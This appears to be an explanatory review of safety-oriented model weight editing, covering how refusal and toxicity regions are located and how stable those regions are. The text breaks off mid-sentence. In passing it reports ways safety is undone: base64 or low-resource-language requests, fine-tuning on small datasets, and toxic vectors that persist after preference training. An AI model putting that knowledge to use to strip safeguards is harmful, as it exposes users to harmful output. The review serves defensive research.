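# Editing language model weights for safety: finding the parameters, changing them, and the damage to general robustness

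## What it means to edit a model's weights for safety

Model editing changes a chosen behavior of a trained neural network by altering selected weights directly, with little or no further training. Researchers developed it on image models and later used it to correct single facts in language models. In safety work, the usual aim is to make a language model refuse harmful requests more reliably, or write less toxic text, without changing its other answers. Editing is attractive partly because retraining a large model is expensive, while an edit may change only one matrix out of hundreds. It is difficult because the same weights serve many purposes.

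### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it does this calculation. A large model has billions of them, arranged in matrices, and training sets their values.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own: each component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the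 computation of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. (The formula omits a normalisation step.) The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This makes it possible to isolate one component's contribution and change it. But whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit to a matrix in layer 10 also alters the input of every later layer.

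The attention module is a set of attention heads that run in parallel. For each token position, a head calculates how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of the information there to the current position. Heads are how information moves from one word to another. The MLP layer handles one position at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

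The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, typically to about four times its length, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original length. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear one, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the different roles of heads and MLP layers with the Golden Gate Bridge. Heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and the MLP layer then combines the two into a feature for the bridge itself.

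Many editing methods change the weights of MLP layers because these layers often retrieve facts. But as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Reducing such a neuron's activation to suppress one concept can disturb the others.

### How training produces refusal

A new model is first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection, some of it harmful. This objective doesn't reward refusing requests. Models learn to refuse mainly through safety fine-tuning, a further round of training in which human labellers, or another language model following a written rubric, give feedback on responses. This training adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same matrices that handle grammar, arithmetic and everything else, without adding a new component.

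Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) collects several studies that treat fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities learned in pretraining. In one of them, Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the probabilities of only a very small fraction of tokens, mostly those related to safety disclaimers and conversational style, and that the effect was strongest early in the text. A small amount of further training on adversarial examples can undo a model's refusals. Requests in base64 (a way of encoding text as letters and digits), or in languages with little training data, sometimes get past them. Against the wrapper view, Clymer and colleagues found cases in which fine-tuning gave a model new capabilities.

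If refusal were only a thin wrapper, it would be easier to find in the weights, since there would be less to find, but it would also be less durable. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that turns refusal up or down. Barez and colleagues warn that other structures with a causal role in refusal may remain undiscovered.

### A formal definition

Write $f_W$ for a model with weights $W$. An edit replaces $W$ with $W' = W + \Delta$. In locate-and-edit methods, which first identify the weights responsible for a behaviour and then change only those, $\Delta$ is zero almost everywhere. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the goal in terms of an edit input $x_e$ and the desired output $y_e$. Around this pair lies a set $I$ of in-scope inputs, which the edit should affect, and outside it a set $O$ of unrelated ones:

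$$f_{W'}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in I \\ f_W(x) & \text{if } x \in O \end{cases}$$

Researchers usually judge an edit by its reliability, generalisation and locality. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates these with an edit that changes a model's answer for the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The edit is reliable if the model now gives "Joe Biden" a higher probability than "Donald Trump". It generalises if the model also gives the new name when the question is reworded, for example to ask who currently holds the office. It is local if the model still answers "Emmanuel Macron" when asked about the president of France.

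Yao and colleagues measure reliability and generalisation as accuracy, on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. They measure locality as the share of unrelated inputs on which the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_{W'}(x) = f_W(x)\}$$

The earlier *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) used a finer metric, KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It changes when the model's probabilities shift, even if the top answer stays the same.

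An edit can pass two of these tests and fail the other. In one comparison, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on counterfactual statements. The model gave the new answer 99.9% of the time, and 97.5% of the time when they reworded the prompt. Only 1% of its answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same.

The definition is harder to apply to safety than to facts. A refusal can take many forms, so a person or a classifier has to judge whether the output is acceptable instead of checking it against one right answer. The in-scope set is also open-ended, since nobody can list every way of asking for help with a poison. The out-of-scope inputs that matter most are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. The model should still answer these, and refusing them is called over-refusal.

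### How editing differs from related techniques

In the narrow sense, editing a model means directly changing its stored weights. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) applies it to any intervention after pretraining, and Yao and colleagues include systems that leave the original model unchanged and send some inputs to a second one.

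Fine-tuning also changes stored weights, but through many small training steps over a dataset, and often across the whole model. Some edits start from the result of a fine-tuning run, so there is no sharp line between the two methods. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the stored weights do not change, so the effect is temporary. A system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, changes only the input, and whoever runs the model can delete it.

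Machine unlearning is the field closest to model editing. According to *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), both can first locate the parameters to change and then modify them, but unlearning tries to eliminate the influence of some knowledge without creating a new answer in its place. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which editing resolves conflicts in a model's knowledge and unlearning erases information to protect privacy. Safety edits often fall between the two because they suppress a harmful answer and replace it with a refusal.

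### Four properties that go by the name of robustness

Papers on editing use "robustness" for several properties, which need separate names because a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

| Term | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| General robustness | Ordinary performance on inputs that differ from those in training and testing | Blurred photographs, misspelt questions |
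| General ability | Performance on ordinary, unshifted tasks | Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks |
| Jailbreak resistance | Refusal of harmful requests under prompts written to defeat it | A harmful request in code or inside a role-play |
| Edit robustness | Whether the edited behaviour itself holds on new wordings, formats and hostile inputs | The same request in another language |

For general ability, researchers often add perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A rise after an edit signals damage.

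Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, measured general robustness and edit robustness separately in image models. For a classifier edited to recognise vehicles on snow, a test of general robustness uses blurred pictures of every kind of object, while a test of edit robustness uses blurred pictures of vehicles on snow. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), a study of language models, uses "robustness" in its title to mean edit robustness. It warns of "pseudo-detoxification", in which toxicity appears to fall although the edit has failed to suppress the behaviour.

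Jailbreak resistance and edit robustness overlap when an edit changes refusal behaviour, because a hostile prompt then tests both. For other edits, they are separate properties. An edit that corrects a fact may still work when the prompt is reworded, yet make the model easier to jailbreak.

### From image generators to language models

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, introduced the idea with image generators. They treated one layer as an associative memory, a matrix that maps a key (a context, such as the top of a tower) to a value (the shape to draw there). They looked for the change that would store a new value for one key while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible. This method let them remove watermarks from a generator's pictures of churches and make trees grow out of the towers. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing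 a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the method to image classifiers. Using a single altered picture of a police van, they got a classifier to treat snowy road as ordinary road, which reduced its errors on several other kinds of vehicle in snow. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. They also repaired a model that labelled household objects as iPods whenever someone stuck a paper reading "iPod" on them. Fine-tuning on the same example also removed many of those errors, but damaged the model's performance elsewhere.

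Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) extended this kind of editing to language models in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, ROME, rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model places, for example, Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. Later that year, Ilharco and colleagues proposed task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. One of the first uses of task arithmetic was to make GPT-2 less toxic.

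### Why safety researchers took an interest

Fine-tuning is the main tool for making language models safe, but Anwar and colleagues argue that it is not good enough. It leaves unwanted knowledge and capabilities in the model, where a clever prompt or a little more training can bring them out. Training on known attacks does not reliably protect against new attacks made by the same method, partly because a model may learn superficial features of the few examples it sees. Anwar and colleagues therefore call for scalable ways to make targeted changes to models, and model editing is one candidate.

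Anwar and colleagues were sceptical of the candidate methods and saw no reliable set of tools for cleanly removing specific information from a model. All the methods depend on attributing a capability to a few editable components, and the interpretability tools used for this are not robust and do not scale well. Writing the desired change into the prompt remained a strong baseline, although an insecure one, because attackers can extract prompts. Most work on removal had also dealt with specific facts, whereas safety requires changes to broader capabilities.

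They also say that a good removal method should work in new circumstances, beat simple baselines such as an instruction in the prompt, and leave unrelated tasks unharmed. The removal should also survive further fine-tuning, relearning from material in the prompt, and jailbreaks. This standard is harder to meet than reliability, generalisation and locality, none of which involves an opponent. It suits safety better because some users will try to reverse the edit.

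Weight editing is also of interest for models with public weights. Barez and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads such a model can remove an external filter, whereas an edit is part of the weights. The protection is limited, since the same person can fine-tune the model. Two years after the review by Anwar and colleagues, Barez and colleagues still call it an open challenge to go from explaining a mechanism to controlling it reliably.

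### The steps of an edit

1. Choose the behaviour and collect prompts that define it: harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and unrelated material.
2. Find the safety region, meaning the weights, neurons, heads or layers that carry the behaviour, and check by intervention that they really do. Task arithmetic skips this step, because a task vector can cover all the weights.
3. Change the weights, by rewriting one layer, by adding or subtracting weight differences, or by rescaling selected heads, neurons or weights.
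4. Test whether the new behaviour holds on fresh wordings, formats and hostile prompts.
5. Measure what else has changed, including general ability, general robustness and over-refusal.
6. Weigh the gain against the damage, then accept the edit, weaken it or discard it.

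## Methods for finding the parameters behind unsafe behaviour

An editor who wants to change only a few weights must first find the ones that matter. All the main methods start from a model and a set of prompts, but they return anything from single entries of a matrix to a block of nine whole layers. Some methods intervene on the model and measure how its output changes, while others only compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. A comparison takes little compute, but part of a model can respond differently to harmful prompts without playing any role in refusing them.

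### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. The method uses a prompt with a known subject and one right answer, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". It measures how much the residual stream at each layer and token position contributes to that answer.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher records the residual stream at every layer and position.
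2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model now lacks information about the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one layer and position the researcher replaces the corrupted vector with the recorded clean one. The model continues from there. The researcher repeats this run for every layer and position.

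If $P$ is the probability of the right answer in each run, then

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the clean probability is 60%, the noise lowers it to 10%, and restoring one vector brings it back to 35%. The total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25, so restoring this vector recovers half of the lost probability. The vector must therefore carry much of the information that later layers use. A low indirect effect is harder to interpret, because the information may be spread over several positions, none of which is enough alone. The indirect effects also don't add up to the total effect, because a restored vector already includes everything that earlier layers added to it.

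Across 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found that the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. They had expected strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, but the strong effect in the middle layers was a new finding. When they restored only the MLP layers' contribution at the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

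Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration with the MLP layers frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had no effect, so its earlier effect had depended on the MLP layers above. Freezing attention instead did not remove the effect. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

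Causal tracing locates the activations that affect an output, but a researcher must still infer which weights to edit. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so the peak at layer 15 doesn't identify a single storage location. The method is also awkward to apply to safety because a harmful request has no single subject to corrupt and a refusal has no single right word. The researcher has to decide what to corrupt and which output to track.

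### Scoring single weights on safety and ordinary prompts

A finer method scores each weight separately for its importance to refusal and to ordinary tasks, then selects the weights that rank high only for refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues applied it to the versions of Llama-2-chat with 7 billion and 13 billion weights in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They used two datasets, one pairing harmful requests with the model's refusals and the other pairing ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

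The scores come from pruning, the practice of shrinking a model by dropping its least useful weights. The first, SNIP, uses the loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is low when the model finds the response likely. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $W$,

$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

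The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Multiplying it by the weight estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. This is a first-order estimate, so it ignores curvature and any interaction between weights. Taking the absolute value before averaging over the dataset $D$ keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out.

The other score, Wanda, needs no derivatives:

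$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over all the response tokens in the dataset, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean norm of that list. The layer multiplies input $j$ by the weight and adds the product to output $i$, so the score is the size of the weight's contribution to the layer's output. A large weight scores low if its input is nearly always close to zero.

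Wei and colleagues ranked the weights within each row of a matrix. If $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$ per cent by safety score and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$ per cent by score on ordinary prompts (the $u$ stands for utility), the safety region is the set difference

$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p)$$

The calculation is easy to follow for a row of four weights with Wanda scores:

| Weight | Magnitude | Input norm, safety prompts | Input norm, ordinary prompts | Safety score | Ordinary score |
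|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With both cut-offs at 50%, the top two weights on safety prompts are 1 and 2, and the top two on ordinary prompts are 1 and 4. Removing the second set from the first leaves only weight 2. Weight 1 has the highest safety score, but it matters just as much for ordinary prompts, so editing it would also damage the model's handling of those. Weight 2 is specific to safety because its input is five times as large on safety prompts as on ordinary ones.

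Wei and colleagues used SNIP scores and a search over many values of $p$ and $q$ to isolate a region of about 3% of the weights. They also used a matrix decomposition to find important directions in each layer's output, which they call ranks. After they excluded directions that ordinary tasks use, about 2.5% of the ranks remained. The models' refusal depends on these regions much more than their ordinary abilities do. The percentages partly reflect the limits of the search, which compared only regions below 3% of the weights and updates of fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks. A small region is enough to affect refusal, but the share of the model involved in safety may differ from these percentages.

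The subtraction was essential because the weights with the highest safety scores were also vital to ordinary performance. Wei and colleagues explain that to decline a request for steps to commit fraud, a model must first understand the request and then write a grammatical reply, both of which draw on general abilities. Important safety weights and important ordinary weights overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

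They also tried probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of one attention head. In the smaller model, the classifiers for more than half of the 1,024 heads were over 95% accurate. Yet the set difference was a better guide to what refusal depends on than the best-scoring heads were. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it at a head is weak evidence of what that head does.

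Wei and colleagues tried to protect the safety region by freezing its top weights while fine-tuning the smaller model on harmless instructions, a process that often weakens refusals by accident. After 50 examples, the model complied with 91% of harmful requests whether they had frozen none of the weights or 48% of them. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. A later method, described by NC State News, sorts a model's units into safety-critical, utility-critical, mixed and redundant ones. But in that work, freezing certain safety-critical components let the model keep its safety while it learned new tasks.

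### Scoring neurons by what changes inside the model

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, work with larger units. They define a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP layers. Their method needs harmful prompts but no model answers, and returns a list of neurons. For a prompt $x$, the score of neuron $N$ in layer $\ell$ is the distance between the layer's output with and without that neuron:

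$$I(N, x) = \lVert h_{\ell}^{\setminus N}(x) - h_{\ell}(x) \rVert_2$$

A neuron counts as active on a prompt if its score reaches a chosen threshold, and as a safety neuron if it is active on every harmful prompt in the collection. This excludes a neuron that responds strongly to requests about weapons but not to requests about fraud.

Computing the score directly would require a separate run for each neuron, which Zhao and colleagues avoid. In an MLP layer, leaving out one neuron subtracts its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights from the layer's output, so they can use matrix operations to score all the neurons together. For attention, they approximate the effect of leaving out a neuron by the change in the attention pattern.

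Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In each model, the safety neurons made up less than 1% of the parameters, and refusal depended on them far more than on randomly chosen neurons. These neurons were concentrated in early layers, roughly the first ten in Llama-2 and Mistral and the first 16 in Llama-3. In Llama-2, 77% of them belonged to attention. Zhao and colleagues think this makes sense because spotting a threat mostly requires understanding the request, which they attribute to attention, and little retrieval of knowledge.

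Researchers disagree about where such neurons are. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) note in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* that some researchers find them in the MLP layers and others in attention. This is partly because researchers measure different things. Wei and colleagues found that safety and ordinary behaviour are easier to separate in the MLP layers, which can be true even if attention contains more of the neurons that respond to harmful prompts.

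The basic method of Zhao and colleagues has no equivalent of the set difference, so a neuron needed to read any English sentence could pass the test by being active on every harmful prompt. They checked that ordinary benchmark scores depended little on the neurons they found, but acknowledge some overlap with neurons that serve general tasks, which they call foundation neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which locates safety neurons by a different method, also found that these neurons overlap heavily with those behind helpfulness.

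A more constructive check is to train only the located neurons, which Zhao and colleagues did with 50 examples of refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, fell from 65.5% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 70.8% to 4.5% in Mistral, with no loss on the general benchmarks. These neurons are clearly a good place to intervene, but others might be too, since the paper compares this training with a different safety method and not with training an equally small random set of neurons.

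Training only the safety neurons that were not foundation neurons made the gain more durable. After later fine-tuning on mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score was 26.0%, compared with 41.0% without this preparation. The overlap matters because ordinary fine-tuning changes the shared neurons.

The results also depend on the language of the prompts. Zhao and colleagues compared English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and typically found less than 30% overlap between the safety neurons of any two languages. A region located with English prompts may therefore leave out most of the parameters that refusal in Thai depends on. However, the later paper *Who Transfers Safety?* identifies a small set of safety neurons shared between languages with much training data and languages with little. Strengthening them made refusals more consistent across languages. In another later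 study, Liang and colleagues found that amplifying English safety neurons reduced harmful responses in several other languages, although the benefit varied widely.

### Locating whole layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) look for a run of consecutive layers that distinguishes malicious prompts from normal ones. Their method uses both kinds of prompt, plus harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to identify the first and last layers of the run.

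The first stage uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when their directions are identical. The researcher takes the vector at the last token of each prompt because it can contain information from the whole prompt. At every layer, the researcher averages the similarity over many pairs of normal prompts, and separately over many pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. The two averages are about the same in the early layers. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs become much less similar than the normal pairs, and the layers where this difference emerges are the first candidates.

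The second stage uses over-refusal. The researcher multiplies the weights of the candidate layers by a number slightly above 1 and counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model now refuses, then extends the range by one layer and counts again. Refusals rise if the added layer contributes to safety and fall if it doesn't, because amplifying a layer that doesn't contribute dilutes the effect. The range that produces the most refusals marks the boundaries.

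Gahyun Baek's slides on the paper list the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The gap was absent from the versions that developers had released from before safety training, which suggests that safety training produces it. When Li, Yao and colleagues kept these layers fixed during fine-tuning, the models retained much more of their safety than under full fine-tuning. In the two Llama models, the range covers between a fifth and three tenths of the network, so it locates the relevant parameters much less precisely than a list of weights would.

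The scaling stage provides stronger evidence than the similarity stage because it is an intervention. A gap in similarity shows only that the layers represent malicious prompts differently, and the probing results of Wei and colleagues are a reason not to infer a cause from that. However, the scaling stage measures excessive refusal of harmless prompts, which may not depend on quite the same layers as proper refusal of harmful ones.

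Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same gap in all the safety-trained models it examined, using its own layer-by-layer comparison. However, Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, could not reproduce the published layer ranges. The gap therefore seems well supported, but its exact boundaries seem much less so.

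### MLP vectors that promote toxic words

The methods above look for the weights behind refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked instead for the weights that produce the unwanted text. They studied GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers that has a tendency to continue some prompts with insults and obscenities. Their approach relies on rewriting the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

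$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the input $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. A value vector raises the probability of any word whose vector points in a similar direction. Researchers can therefore list the words that a neuron promotes without running the model on any text.

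To find the value vectors that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's last-layer activity for 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The classifier was right 94% of the time. It is itself a vector, so they could compare it with the model's roughly 98,000 value vectors and pick out the 128 most similar. Some of these promoted obscenities, and others promoted insults or words of disapproval, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

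Interventions during text generation confirmed the vectors' role in toxic output. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the average toxicity score was 0.453 without intervention. Subtracting one layer-19 value vector lowered it to 0.305, and subtracting the classifier's vector lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24 in both cases.

Next, they trained the model to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. These vectors became active less often because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream, so that it no longer matched the keys of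 the toxic neurons.

The shift came mainly from nearly inactive neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still gives a slightly negative output instead of exactly zero, so a small change to its value vector has a tiny effect in the opposite direction. Across thousands of neurons, these effects add up. Lee and colleagues suspect that the training method favours this solution because it penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. Preference training had bypassed the toxic vectors without removing them, and they showed that the old behaviour could return. They raise the possibility of editing the toxic weights directly as a more lasting fix.

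*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, corrected part of this account. The team repeated the analysis in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the activity of the toxic neurons to the levels seen after DPO and left all other neurons alone. If DPO worked only by quietening those neurons, this should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

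The rest of the effect was spread over all the MLP neurons. After training, a little over half moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement was the net effect. A search for toxic neurons would miss some of the useful changes, because they strengthened neurons that push against toxic language.

The weights that can produce an unwanted behaviour and the weights that training used to suppress it are separate targets for editing. Searching for value vectors finds the weights that can produce the behaviour, which are few and easy to interpret. The weights used to suppress it may be too widely spread for any small region to capture. The experiment by Yang and colleagues measured how far DPO had suppressed the toxic vectors, not the effect of suppressing them completely, so it doesn't show what editing those vectors could achieve.

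### Granularity, data and cost

The table compares the methods. The data column gives the amounts that Li, Su and colleagues list for the weight, neuron and layer methods, and the amounts from the original studies for the rest.

| Method | What it returns | Data | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | Layer and token position | 1,000 facts with known answers | One run per layer and position, for each prompt |
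| SNIP and Wanda (Wei and colleagues) | Single weights | 128 refusals and as many ordinary answers | SNIP: derivatives for each example. Wanda: an ordinary run |
| Safety neurons (Zhao and colleagues) | Rows or columns of matrices | 200 harmful prompts | Scores for all neurons, calculated in parallel |
| Safety layers (Li, Yao and colleagues) | A block of layers | 100 prompts for the first stage, 731 for the second | Writing and checking answers for each candidate range |
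| Toxic vectors (Lee and colleagues) | Columns of an MLP layer's second matrix | 561,808 labelled comments | Training one linear classifier |

Computation rarely limits the use of these five methods, and none requires retraining the language model. Causal tracing needs the most repeated runs. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 restored runs, and more if the researcher tests attention and MLP layers separately. NLSR, a further method that Li, Su and colleagues describe, does need training. It first produces a more strongly safety-trained version of the model, using 2,000 examples and a small set of added matrices, and then looks for the important weights within those matrices.

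A few hundred prompts are enough to calculate the scores, but good ones are harder to obtain. Li, Su and colleagues found that different sets of harmful prompts lead to safety regions that overlap only partly. The ordinary prompts matter too, because the set difference can exclude only the weights behind general abilities that those prompts exercise. If they contain no arithmetic, a weight that arithmetic depends on can end up in the safety region.

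How precisely the parameters must be located depends on the planned edit. Rewriting a layer means choosing one matrix, so a map of layers is enough. Rescaling needs a list of heads, neurons or weights. A finer list permits a smaller change but depends more on the accuracy of each score. SNIP and Wanda score each weight as though the others stayed fixed, which does not hold when an edit changes thousands of weights at once.

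## Whether the located parameters are the right ones

A method that ranks weights by importance always returns a top 1%, even if the model has no distinct safety region. A successful edit at the chosen location doesn't show that the location is right either, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere. Researchers have therefore checked the located weights independently by repeating the search with other prompts, editing other locations for comparison, copying the located weights into a second model, and freezing them during further training.

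### Overlap between regions found with different prompts

Li, Su and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful safety region. The first two, reliability and locality, come from model editing. Reliability means that changing the region should change how safely the model responds, and locality means that the change should leave other abilities alone. The third, convergent identifiability, means that different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region, since a real property of the model shouldn't depend on which prompts the researcher chose. Earlier studies had checked the first two to some extent but not the third, so Li, Su and colleagues tested it for SNIP and Wanda scores, safety neurons, safety layers and NLSR.

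They took the harmful prompts from each original study, added nine new samples from public collections, and ran the search once for each of the ten sets. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_0, \dots, S_9) = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

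Identical regions score 1, and regions with no component common to all ten score 0. Li, Su and colleagues then removed the components that also ranked high for ordinary prompts and measured the overlap again.

| Method | Overlap of the ten regions | Overlap without ordinary-task components |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP (single weights) | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda (single weights) | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
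| Safety neurons | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

These figures understate how similar the regions are, because overlap across ten sets is a strict measure. Suppose each region has 100 weights, 80 shared by all ten regions and 20 unique to it. The IoU is 80 divided by 280, or 0.29, although any two regions share four fifths of their weights. Ten regions chosen at random would have almost nothing in common, so the overlap clearly reflects something about the model.

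The second column is more worrying for anyone editing the weights. Much of the overlap between the regions consisted of components that ordinary tasks also use. The components left after removing these are the ones an editor would most like to change, and they depend more on the choice of prompts.

NLSR's low scores may arise because different pairs of LoRA matrices can produce the same change to the model. NLSR adds these matrices in pairs, and the product of each pair is the change. Ten training runs could therefore change the model in similar ways and still have the largest values in their matrices in different places.

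Li, Su and colleagues could not get a region to compare from the safety-layer method. Its similarity stage produced the same pattern with all ten prompt sets, but they could not match the published results for its scaling stage. The original code for counting refusals of harmless prompts was not available, so they used keywords and a GPT-4 judge. The upper end of the layer range also changed with the prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusals peaked at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on the set.

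How much the regions overlap depends partly on how similar the prompts are. Li, Su and colleagues located safety neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the overlap shrank as they added prompt sets one at a time. It fell by only 3.3% when the last set added was one of the nine new samples, which covered nearly the same subjects, but by 23.7% when the last set was the original study's prompts. Testing stability with several samples from one dataset will therefore make the regions look more stable than they are.

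Li, Su and colleagues say that their work tests consistency and does not negate the methods' demonstrated effects. It covers mostly English prompts, a few models of moderate size and one kind of overlap measure. They suggest that safety may involve different weights for different inputs, that the safety region may be real but lack a sharp boundary, or that other neurons may take over when a researcher constrains the first ones. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports safety neurons that were consistent across trials.

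### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers in turn. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, their score for an edit is the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

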